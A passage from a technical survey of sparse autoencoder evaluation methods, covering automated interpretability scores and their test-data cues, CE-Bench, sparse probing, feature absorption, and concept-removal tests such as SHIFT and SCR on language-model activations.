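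Autointerp scores have differed very little between SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues report that statistically significant differences have been hard to obtain, and that Anthropic's interpretability team found in August 2024 that most variants performed about equally well, though better than the basic ReLU design. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and suggests that autointerp scores may not be enough to evaluate an SAE.

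Human raters could not separate the designs either, but they graded only a few hundred latents, and SAEBench's sample is much larger. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15 (a guess), 1,000 latents per SAE should be enough to detect a difference of about 0.02 between two SAEs, not counting the noise from scoring the same SAE twice. So sample size is probably not the main problem. Either typical latents are about equally readable in most designs, or the test is too easy to show the differences.

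### Strong examples and easy negatives

The test may be too easy, because its active sequences come mostly from the top of the latent's activation range, as do the examples used to write the description. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for which a description based on the strongest examples was about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A description based on the whole range added colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy". On a test that covered the whole range, the first description scored 0.74 on detection and the second 0.93. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown that the first description was too narrow.

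Paulo and colleagues got better scores on average by sampling from the whole range, but this can also produce worse descriptions. For a latent about food and leftovers, the describer wrote a vague statement about prepositions and articles from the mixed examples, scoring 0.54, and a correct description from the top examples, scoring 0.89. One argument for SAEBench's choice is that strong activations matter most, because a latent changes the reconstruction in proportion to its value. That is reasonable if the aim is to label what a latent mainly does, but it leaves weak activations largely untested.

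The inactive sequences are easy for a different reason, which is that they make up a much smaller share of the test than of ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge using its description correctly identifies 80% of active passages (sensitivity) and 98% of inactive ones (specificity). The description would score 0.93 in SAEBench's test. In 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the judge would flag about 21, and on average fewer than one of those would activate the latent, so precision (the share of flagged passages that are correct) would be 4%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would increase precision to 44% but add only 0.014 to the score.

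Random passages also rarely contain anything close to the concept. If a concept appears in one passage out of 1,000, there is a 1% chance that at least one of the ten random passages contains it. The test therefore almost never includes a case where the concept is present but the latent is inactive, which readers also miss. Paulo and colleagues point out that random passages can't show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. They suggest taking inactive passages from latents with similar decoder directions. According to earlier work they cite, a significant fraction of current descriptions would fail to distinguish such latents.

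Gao and colleagues had objected on related grounds that simulation scores favour recall, the share of a latent's activations that its description covers. Their alternative, Neuron to Graph, describes a latent by patterns of tokens and measures both precision and recall on new text. It needs no judge, but it can only describe what token patterns can express.

### The describer and the judge

Errors by the language models can also cause a low score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, described one latent as web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it. The latent responds to the programming language Dart. Another latent was described as "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both latents are interpretable, but a test based on the original descriptions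 would have given them low scores.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent propose competing descriptions and test them on new prompts, which produced better descriptions than writing them in one attempt. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a structured description language, and the resulting descriptions were as accurate but more concise and consistent. Scores also depend on the judge, and Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller judge lowers them.

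The usual response to these weaknesses is to have everyone use the same describer and judge, as SAEBench does, so that the weaknesses affect all SAEs equally. This works for rankings if all designs are in fact affected equally, which nobody has established. It does not help with comparisons across papers. Van der Ben and colleagues found in 2026 that settings such as the corpus and the sampling of examples affect autointerp scores more than the SAE's architecture does.

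Some latents have no good description in terms of input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the language model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6. They also devised a score for how well a description predicts the effect of intervening on a latent, and this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing. So a latent with a low autointerp score may still have an effect on the output that is easy to describe.

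### Cues in the test data

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the answers to some tests can be inferred from how their passages are built. The main example is fuzzing data that Neuronpedia stores for 500 latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small. The activating passages are 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of them. That token is nearly always marked in activating passages and almost never marked in inactive ones. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items.

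Neuronpedia's data doesn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, whose exact version is uncertain. If the marks on inactive passages were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the judges. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

Other pipelines have their own cues. The current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. In OpenAI's simulation data, each neuron's five strongest passages come first. Predicting activity only on those five gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160.

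These results don't show that the judges use the cues. GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, and in the few Neuronpedia items where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer (16 per judge), the judges rarely followed it. Chen also ran a preregistered test of whether the cues change the ranking of latents, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. For 49 latents, Jev's average simulation score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on windows cut at random offsets from natural text. But the two rankings correlated at 0.73, and the test did not show that the cue had reordered the latents, though with one scorer and 49 latents it could have missed a moderate effect. The cues are therefore a good reason to distrust the absolute level of such scores, but a weaker reason to distrust published rankings.

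SAEBench also centres its windows on the peak, but it shows them to the judge without marks, so the rules based on marks cannot be applied to it. The nearest equivalent is the rule that always answers "does not activate". Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule of this kind next to every result, which for SAEBench would be 0.71. A control with shuffled descriptions would also be useful. On the random-offset windows, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when each latent received another latent's description, which is good evidence that Jev was using the descriptions.

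### Scoring without a description

Paulo and Belrose test latents without a describer. In their view, a latent can be interpretable even if its meaning can't be put briefly into words, as long as a person can tell which passages belong. Their main test is the odd-one-out task, which they call intruder detection. The evaluator sees four passages that activate a latent, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one that doesn't. The active tokens are marked, as are random tokens in the intruder. Guessing is correct 20% of the time.

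The two researchers served as the human judges for 56 latents from SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top of the range. The Spearman correlation between their success rates and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.85. This is much higher than the 0.59 for detection, but the comparison favors the intruder test because the people and the language model were doing the same task in it. The result shows that Claude can stand in for a person at finding intruders, but not that finding intruders is the right measure of interpretability.

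A variant of the task suggests that many latents change their meaning with activation strength. All five passages activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different part of its activation range. If latents switched on for a single concept, the intruder could be found only by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when it was among the weakest activations and the other four were among the strongest.

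Intruder detection still depends on which model is the judge, since Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27%. It may also share a weakness with reading by hand. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the top sentences along random directions usually had something in common, so an intruder among them might be easy to spot even though the direction was random.

### CE-Bench, and agreement between proxies

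Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, also remove the language model judge, which they argue introduces randomness and bias and makes results hard to reproduce. Their benchmark uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. The two stories in a pair describe the subject in opposite ways. For the subject "computer", one is about an enormously powerful machine, and the other is about a device that can't add two numbers.

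For each pair, let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the SAE's average latent values over the two stories. CE-Bench computes

$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad I = \max |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs and the maximum is over latents. $C$, the contrastive score, is large if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. $I$, the independence score, is large if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject. The final score is $C + I - \alpha S$, where $S$ is a sparsity term (a higher value seems to mean more active latents). The paper also describes scaling each vector to run from 0 to 1 before taking the maximum. Taken literally, that would make every maximum equal to 1, and the paper's own example has values of 109 and 196, so the real calculation must be somewhat different.

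CE-Bench counts only the maximum, so it measures whether an SAE has at least one latent that responds strongly to each contrast, while SAEBench's autointerp score measures how describable an average latent is. An SAE could easily score well on one and poorly on the other.

Even so, Gulko and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. This figure probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because they chose α = 0.25 to give the best match with SAEBench and report no check on held-out SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. With 48 SAEs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.53 to 0.83, even ignoring the tuning. The comparison also leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores.

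Part of the agreement probably comes from sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser SAEs often do better on interpretability, so any formula that rewards sparsity will agree with their scores to some extent, whatever else it measures. Gulko and colleagues do not give a ranking by L0 alone, which would be the natural comparison.

Even a clean correlation of 0.71 would prove less than it seems to. If CE-Bench correlates at 0.71 with the autointerp score, and the autointerp score correlates at 0.59 with human judgement, then CE-Bench's correlation with human judgement must lie within

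$$0.71 \times 0.59 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.71^2)(1 - 0.59^2)}$$

which is anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. (The 0.59 is across latents and the 0.71 across SAEs, so this is only an illustration.) The value is probably positive, but the only way to find out is to compare CE-Bench with people directly.

Proxy metrics do not always agree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested SAEs for vision models and found that the standard interpretability metrics correlated neither with one another nor with an autointerp score adapted to images. A user study supported the autointerp score. Gulko and colleagues recommend using CE-Bench as a lightweight filter during SAE development and several metrics for the final evaluation. That seems about right, because CE-Bench is fast but its main support is agreement with a score that agrees only moderately with people.

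## Tests on labelled concepts: sparse probing and feature absorption

Autointerp starts with a latent and produces a description of it. Two of SAEBench's metrics, sparse probing and feature absorption, instead start with a concept that people have already labelled, such as text in French, and are used to identify the latents that track it. They don't require a language model as judge, but they do require reliable labels.

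### How k-sparse probing works

An ordinary probe can use every entry of an activation, so it can detect a concept that is spread over thousands of entries. A k-sparse probe is limited to k entries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023) used such probes to search seven language models for neurons that detect any of over 100 features. If one neuron or latent is enough to detect French, someone looking for that concept only has to check that neuron or latent.

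The hard part is choosing the k latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents has about 10²² different sets of five, which is far too many to try. The usual shortcut is to score each latent separately and keep the best. SAEBench scores them by the difference in average value between texts with and without the concept, because Gurnee and colleagues found that this works about as well as more complex methods. The whole procedure has five steps:

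1. Take 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing, each cut to 128 tokens.
2. Encode every token with the SAE and average each latent's value over the text, so that a text has one number per latent.
3. For each latent, subtract the average over negative examples from the average over positive ones, and keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression on those k numbers.
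5. Report its accuracy on the test texts.

With k = 1, the probe amounts to a cut-off on one latent's average value.

The ranking in step 3 ignores how much a latent's values vary. Suppose one latent averages 20 on French texts and 17 on others, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Another averages 1 on French texts and 0 on others, with almost no variation. The second latent detects French nearly perfectly, but the k = 1 probe would use the first because its averages differ more, and the SAE would get a poor score for French.

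### SAEBench's tasks and scores

The 35 tasks come from five datasets. The probe must identify the profession in a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a European Parliament text, the programming language of a GitHub file, or the topic of a news article. Each task compares one class with up to four others from the same dataset. Karvonen and colleagues run the test for k = 1, 2 and 5. They focus on k = 1 because a single latent per concept is easiest for a person to use, but they acknowledge that a model may spread some concepts over several latents.

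According to the paper, positive examples make up at least a fifth of each task. If they made up only a fifth, a probe that always answered "no" would score 0.80. Two widely used SAEs score between 0.72 and 0.76 at k = 1, so the examples are probably close to evenly balanced, and such a probe would score about 0.5.

Probing single entries of the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B gives 0.65, and all the SAEs do significantly better. This baseline is easy to beat, since there is little reason for "French" to line up with a single axis of the residual stream. The SAEs' lead over another baseline, principal components, grows substantially as k goes from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be particularly good at concepts that need several latents. The selection rule may also widen this lead, because the components with the largest variance tend to have the largest differences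 in averages, whether or not they are the best detectors.

A probe on the whole activation scores much higher than a sparse one. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1B, a whole-activation probe reached 94% accuracy, and 84% when the model had random weights. A random network has learned nothing about professions or topics, so much of that accuracy must come from which words a text contains. Restricting the probe to a few latents makes the test more informative. With this restriction, SAEs trained on the random model scored about the same as the residual-stream baseline or worse, while SAEs trained on the real model did much better.

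The test is less useful for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores fall within a narrow range and barely distinguish SAEs of different designs, widths or sparsities. Gao and colleagues had already found their own probing metric noisy, even with 61 datasets.

### What a high probing score can hide

The meaning of a score depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues use the concept "politician" to show this. If the dataset contains only names, some of them politicians', the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political. If the negatives are random tokens, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general. SAEBench takes its negatives from the same dataset as the positives, which rules out very general latents but still allows narrower confusions. For example, if most of the nurses in the biographies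 are women, a latent for female pronouns would score fairly well as a latent for nurses.

Averaging over tokens hides other differences. Nearly every French text contains nouns, so a latent for French nouns would do about as well as a latent for French. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend follow-up analysis, and they report both precision and recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags). High precision with low recall suggests that the unit tracks something more specific than the label, while the reverse suggests that it tracks something more general, or several unrelated things. SAEBench's main score is accuracy, which can be the same in both cases.

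The probe uses only the latents' values, not the decoder directions, so it can't show whether a latent that detects French adds anything related to French to the reconstruction.

### The sae-probes version

SAEBench has since gained a second version of the test, called sae-probes, with 113 binary tasks. Its logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The software sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on training examples held back for that purpose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives results from both versions for two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five runs with different random seeds:

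| Test | SAE width | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default sparse probing | 16,000 | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
| Default sparse probing | 65,000 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| sae-probes | 16,000 | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| sae-probes | 65,000 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.800 |

For the wider SAE at k = 1, the standard deviation between runs was 0.009 with the default version and 0.001 with sae-probes. With one run per SAE, a difference between two SAEs has to reach about 0.035 on the default version to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on sae-probes. The paper concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable of the metrics it covers, and attributes this to the larger set of tasks and the cross-validated penalty.

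The two versions also give different results for these SAEs. The narrower SAE scores 0.034 higher at k = 1 on the default version, which is far more than chance would produce over five runs, but there is no difference on sae-probes. The cause must be either the choice of tasks or how the probe is trained. The gap on the default version shrinks to 0.019 at k = 5. This would make sense if the wider SAE had split some concepts among several latents, since splitting lowers the score most when the probe can use only one latent.

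### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call this division feature splitting. A wider SAE often has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B in which one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and having them separate is more useful for some purposes.

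Feature absorption is worse, because it leaves gaps in a latent's activations that follow no rule a person could guess. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a latent for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe on the model's activations detects the S. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

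Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 also represents the first letter. They trained a probe to detect S and compared the latents' decoder directions with the probe's. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have. They then prompted the model for a word's first letter and ablated the latents on "short" one at a time. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent, but had no significant effect once they had removed the S direction from it. Latent 1085 therefore represents "starts with S" as well as "short", and the model uses that information.

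Sparse probing would barely detect this failure. A latent that fails to activate on an arbitrary 5% of S tokens, and never activates on anything else, would still score 97.5% on a balanced test. A few missed tokens matter even less in a test that averages over a whole text. But they would matter to someone who relies on a latent to catch every case of a behaviour, such as bias or deception, the examples Chanin and colleagues mention.

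### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

When the "short" latent is active, the S latent is redundant, like a punctuation latent on a comma. Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can exploit this to lower its training loss. Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The token "short" then has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and other S tokens have $f_1$. The number δ measures absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

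| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on other S tokens | Value on "short" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| "short" latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is perfect for every value of δ. The L1 penalty on that token is λ(2 − δ), so it is lowest when δ = 1 and the S latent is completely silent. Nothing changes on the other S tokens. Training therefore favours absorption as long as "short" appears in the data at all.

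The proof allows the decoder direction of the "short" latent to get longer as δ increases, which trainers usually prevent. If its length stays at one, the latent's value has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

This still falls as δ rises, from 2λ to about 1.41λ, so the conclusion holds with a smaller saving.

Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a small experiment with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one correctly. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present.

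In those tests every feature had a strength of exactly 1. When the researchers let the strength of feature 0 vary a little, the SAE absorbed it only partially. With both features at strength 1, the latent for feature 0 had a value of 0.22 and the latent for feature 1 had 1.27. The formula for fixed-length directions gives exactly these values when δ = 0.78. Full absorption works less well here because one latent can't adjust the strengths of two features separately. The latent for feature 0 stays weakly active to make up the difference, and it switches off when feature 0's strength drops to 0.75.

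Training favors absorption in SAEs without an L1 penalty for a similar reason. If only k latents can be active, using one latent for "short" instead of two leaves room for another, which improves the reconstruction. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features showed the same pattern of absorption.

### The original measurement

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the 26 first letters as concepts. A program can label any token made of English letters, so there is no shortage of data. Their test has four steps:

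1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the one that a k = 1 probe selects, and add another each time the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. For "L" in the split example, the second latent adds about 0.08 and later ones less than 0.01 each, so there are two main latents.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
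4. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The effect is the change in the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) relative to the average of the other letters.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe identifies correctly. Step 2 excludes harmless splitting, because a pair of latents for "l" and "L" counts as complete if together they cover all the tokens.

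The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, with no obvious pattern by layer. They also found it in a small number of SAEs that they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some with TopK, but these provide little evidence on how designs compare. Absorption got worse with width, whereas Gao and colleagues reported that their own metrics, including one for recovering hypothesised features, generally improved as SAEs got larger.

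Sparsity also affected the kind of error. At low L0, first-letter latents tended to be precise but missed many cases, while at high L0 they missed few but were also active on tokens with other first letters. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, since the best L0 differed between letters. No SAE's latents performed as well as the ordinary probe.

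The measured rates are probably too low because the test misses cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent remains weakly active. The test also stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the original token changes nothing.

### How SAEBench changed the metric

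A benchmark that covers all layers couldn't keep the ablation step. In the beta release of December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues replaced it with a measure of how much of the probe direction a latent adds to the reconstruction. They later inspected cases by hand and found that the main latents were often weakly active instead of silent, and that several latents often shared the job of compensating. In some SAEs most cases of absorption had one or both of these features. The current version therefore allows for both:

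| | Original | Beta | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main latents | All silent | Fail to identify the letter | Supply less of the probe direction than the model's activation contains |
| Absorbing latents | One with a dominant effect | One that supplies at least 40% of the probe direction | Any number |
| Evidence | Ablation | Share of the probe direction | Share of the probe direction |
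| Result for a token | Yes or no | Yes or no | A fraction |

Let $p$ be the probe direction, with length one, and $x$ the model's activation on a token. A latent with value $h_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $h_i\, d_i \cdot p$. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total contribution of the absorbing latents, which are other latents with positive contributions. The metric counts absorption on a token if:

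- the probe classifies its first letter correctly
- $M$ is less than $x \cdot p$, so the main latents don't account for all of the concept in the activation
- $A$ is at least a set share of $x \cdot p$.

The token's score is then

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench publishes one minus this average, so that higher is better.

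Suppose that $x \cdot p$ is 10, the main latents supply 3 and the absorbing latents supply 6. The score is 6/9, or 0.67. The remaining 1, which may be reconstruction error or part of the decoder's bias, isn't counted in the score. The original test would have recorded no absorption here, because the main latents are active. If the main latents had supplied the full 10, the score would be 0.

The new score measures something somewhat different from the old one, because it also counts weak activation as absorption. In the example, the main latents are weak but still active, so someone who checks only whether they are on would classify the token correctly. Chanin and colleagues had suggested similar changes in an appendix, and they consider neither version better in all cases. Requiring the main latents to be inactive is better for judging a latent as a classifier, while counting weak activation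 gives a better estimate of how much absorption there is overall. An average of 0.05 could mean that the main latents are inactive on 5% of tokens, or that they lose a tenth of their share on half of them.

Dropping ablation also weakens the evidence. The original test showed that the model used the absorbing latent to name the letter, while the current one shows only that the latent adds the probe's direction to the reconstruction, which later layers may not use.

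The default settings are very permissive too. The minimum share for $A$ is 0, the minimum cosine similarity with the probe is −1, and the number of absorbing latents can be as high as the SAE's width. Any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe direction therefore counts. Suppose $x \cdot p$ is 7.5, the main latents supply 7, and 60 unrelated latents are active, half contributing 0.1 each and half −0.1. Their contributions cancel, but the formula includes only the positive ones, so $A$ is 3 and the score is 0.3 with hardly any real absorption. This should make SAEs with many active latents look worse, but Karvonen and colleagues find less absorption at higher L0. The effect therefore can't dominate the results, though it may inflate all the scores somewhat.

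### Dead latents and the ReLU result

In the beta release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues had trained them with a method that followed *Towards Monosemanticity*, but then switched to a newer one from Anthropic. In the next release, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. On inspection, the researchers attributed the earlier result to a high percentage of dead latents, which never become active.

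This explanation is plausible because absorption requires a specific latent to take over from the general one. An SAE in which most latents are dead is in effect much narrower, and narrower SAEs have less absorption. But the metric also changed between the two releases, so the dead latents may not explain the whole reversal.

An SAE with only 26 latents, one for each first letter, would get an excellent absorption score because it would have no specific latents to absorb anything. Low absorption is therefore a good sign only if the SAE has also learned specific concepts.

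### How few latents the labels reach

With k = 1, the sparse probing score is based on the values of at most 35 latents, or 0.05% of the latents in an SAE with a width of 65,000. With k = 5, the maximum is 175, or 0.27%. The 113 tasks of sae-probes raise these figures to 0.17% and 0.87%. The absorption test can involve many more latents as absorbers, but it evaluates only the main latents for 26 letters.

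These latents were also selected because they best match concepts that already had labels, such as languages, professions, news topics and spelling. An SAE could do well on them and badly on everything else, which Karvonen and colleagues list as a basic limitation of all their supervised metrics. They also attribute some of the noise in the scores to the small number of concepts.

The labels also have to match something the language model represents. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in their supervised metrics on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, and they suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling and professions only weakly. If so, a low score may be due to the language model rather than the SAE.

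It is also unclear how typical first letters are as a test of absorption. Thousands of tokens start with S, and each implies the letter, so a more specific latent has many opportunities to fire in place of the latent for S. Karvonen and colleagues expect the same problem wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "India" implies "Asia". But SAEBench measures absorption only on spelling, so its scores can't show how often a latent for mammals fails to fire on pigs.

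## Tests by intervention: removing or swapping concepts

Sparse probing can identify a latent that is active on French text, but it can't show that anything depends on that latent. Testing for that dependence requires changing the latent and looking for an effect. Four of SAEBench's metrics do this: Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), RAVEL and unlearning. Each removes a concept or swaps it for another, then checks whether the intended change happened and whether anything else changed.

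### Why change the latents

An intervention can separate concepts that a probe confuses because they usually occur together, such as nurses and female pronouns. If zeroing a pronoun latent barely changes a nurse classifier's output, the classifier must rely on something else.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call the size of such a change the latent's indirect effect. For an output $m$, an input $x$ and a latent $a$, it is

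$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value, instead of waiting for a text on which it occurs. The output could be a classifier's score, or how strongly a language model prefers "are" to "is" after "The teachers".

This kind of edit acts through the latent's decoder direction, which sparse probing ignores. If that direction is unrelated to gender, zeroing the latent won't affect a gender classifier, even if the latent's value tracks gender well.

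An experimenter can also steer with a latent by setting it to a value other than zero, often a large or negative one. Steering produces an effect more easily than zeroing does. Suppose ten latents each add 1 to a gender probe's output on biographies of women. Zeroing one leaves 9 of the 10 points. Setting that latent to −9 times its usual value cancels the other nine, so the concept seems to be gone even though the experimenter never found most of the latents that carry it.

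For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues use zeroing in SCR and TPP. Zeroing removes a concept only if the experimenter has found all the latents that carry it, so it tests completeness. It also tests isolation, since zeroing a latent that carries two concepts removes both. SCR and TPP both add the SAE's original reconstruction error back after the edit, so any gender information that the SAE failed to reconstruct remains available to the classifier and counts against completeness.

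| Test | Change to the latents | Where the effect should appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCR | Zero the ones that carry an unwanted cue | Accuracy of a biased classifier |
| TPP | Zero the ones that carry one class | Accuracy of that class's probe, compared with the probes for related classes |
| RAVEL | Copy in values from another entity | The language model's answers about the entity |
| Unlearning | Push the ones for one subject to negative values | The language model's answers to exam questions |

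SCR and TPP apply a linear probe to the edited activations instead of running the language model on them. This is fast, but the experimenters trained the probe. A good result shows that the SAE separates the information the probe uses. The language model may use that information differently or not at all.

### SHIFT, the manual method behind SCR

SHIFT is a method by Marks and colleagues for correcting a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. They demonstrated it on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could tell the professions apart by gender alone.

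To correct it, they first identified 67 latents with large estimated effects on the classifier, from SAEs at many points in the model. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the tokens it affected. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and zeroed them. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

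| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Profession accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After zeroing 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
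| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender would match it about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias. It used no gender labels, and the user did not need to know the wrong cue in advance, but SHIFT does need latents that a person can interpret. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons and gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. SHIFT is still used as a baseline, for example in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which tests it on the same biographies.

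Having a person read dozens of latents for every SAE would be too slow for a benchmark, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They gave it the five texts that most strongly activated a latent and the five tokens that the latent most promoted, and had it rate from 0 to 4 how closely the latent was related to each concept. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These figures are probably a little too high, since they seem to come from the same 60 examples that the researchers used to improve the prompt.

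They also tried a version without a judge, in which gender labels determine which latents to zero. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench uses the version without the filter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced SHIFT's human judgement in a similar way, using labels to choose anywhere from 1 to 200 latents.

The original experiment's results partly support this substitution. Choosing 55 latents by label gave the same average accuracy as choosing them by hand, although accuracy in the worst group was 13 points lower. But a person using SHIFT has to recognise the gender latents from the texts that activate them, so the method fails if the latents are unreadable. Choosing latents by label can work even when they are unreadable, so this version of the test doesn't check whether people can understand them.

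### Spurious Correlation Removal

For professors and nurses, SCR has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on male professors and female nurses only.
2. Train a separate probe to predict gender, and score each latent by its contribution to that probe.
3. Zero the k latents with the largest scores, ignoring sign.
4. Measure how accurately the classifier from step 1 now identifies professions in the balanced set.

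The contribution in step 2 is

$$I = (d \cdot p)\,(\bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-})$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, $p$ is the gender probe's weight vector, and the bracket is the difference in the latent's average value between the two groups. If $d \cdot p$ is 0.5 and the latent averages 6 on biographies of women and 2 on those of men, it scores 2. A latent that averages 20 on both scores 0, even if its direction points straight along the probe's. Because the probe is linear, the scores of all the latents add up to the difference in the probe's average output between women and men, apart from the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. (The appendix of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a ranking by difference in average activation alone, which would leave out the decoder.)

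The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

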